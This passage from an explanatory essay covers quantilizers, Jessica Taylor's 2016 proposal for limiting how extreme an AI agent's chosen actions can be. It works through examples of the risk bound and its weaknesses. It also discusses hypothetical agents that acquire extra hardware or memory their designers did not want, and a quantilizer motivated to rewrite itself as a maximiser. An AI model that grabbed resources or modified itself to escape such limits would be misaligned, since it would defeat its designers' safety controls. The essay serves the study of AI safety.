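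If the robot can also add memory, it has a reason to do so, because each extra bit roughly doubles the largest number it can store. So a finite machine with an unlimited objective has a best action, but it may be an extreme one that its designers would not have wanted. By contrast, a robot whose only goal is to win one game, and which has a 99.9% chance of winning, can gain at most another 0.1 percentage points however much hardware it acquires. It might still take more hardware if doing so had no drawbacks, but even a small drawback could make that a bad choice.

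### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that doesn't look for the best action. Her paper *Quantilizers* starts with a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a process that people consider fairly safe, such as imitating a human. The designer also chooses a fraction *q*. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top *q* of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

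Suppose that when people play the number game, 50% name 10, 40% name 100, 9% name 1,000 and 1% name a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% picks at random from the top tenth of these answers, which are all either 1,000 or a million. It has a 90% chance of naming 1,000 and a 10% chance of naming a million.

The method works even if the reference distribution has no largest number. If a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and names 2<sup>*k*</sup> after *k* tosses, the top sixteenth of her answers are those of 32 or more. A quantilizer can sample from that range without finding a maximum.

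This doesn't solve the number game, because a smaller *q* gives larger numbers and there is no smallest fraction above zero. The reason to stop at a particular *q* has to come from outside the utility function. Taylor's reason is that the utility function may leave out something important.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the reference distribution. If a human would cause a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will cause it with a probability of at most 1 in 100, even if its utility function ignores the disaster. A maximiser has no such guarantee, because it might choose the disastrous action every time.

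The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution. If the human causes the disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% might always cause it. A safe distribution may also contain few useful actions, and the quantilizer can't reliably find an action far rarer than *q*.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. A 1 in 100 risk on each of 100 independent occasions gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, quantilizing each separately could make the pair 10,000 times as likely as it was for the human.

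A quantilizer may choose an action even when it rates others higher, so by Omohundro's reasoning it has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. But rewriting itself is also an action, so the same limit applies. With *q* = 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the process it imitates to take that action in a given choice.
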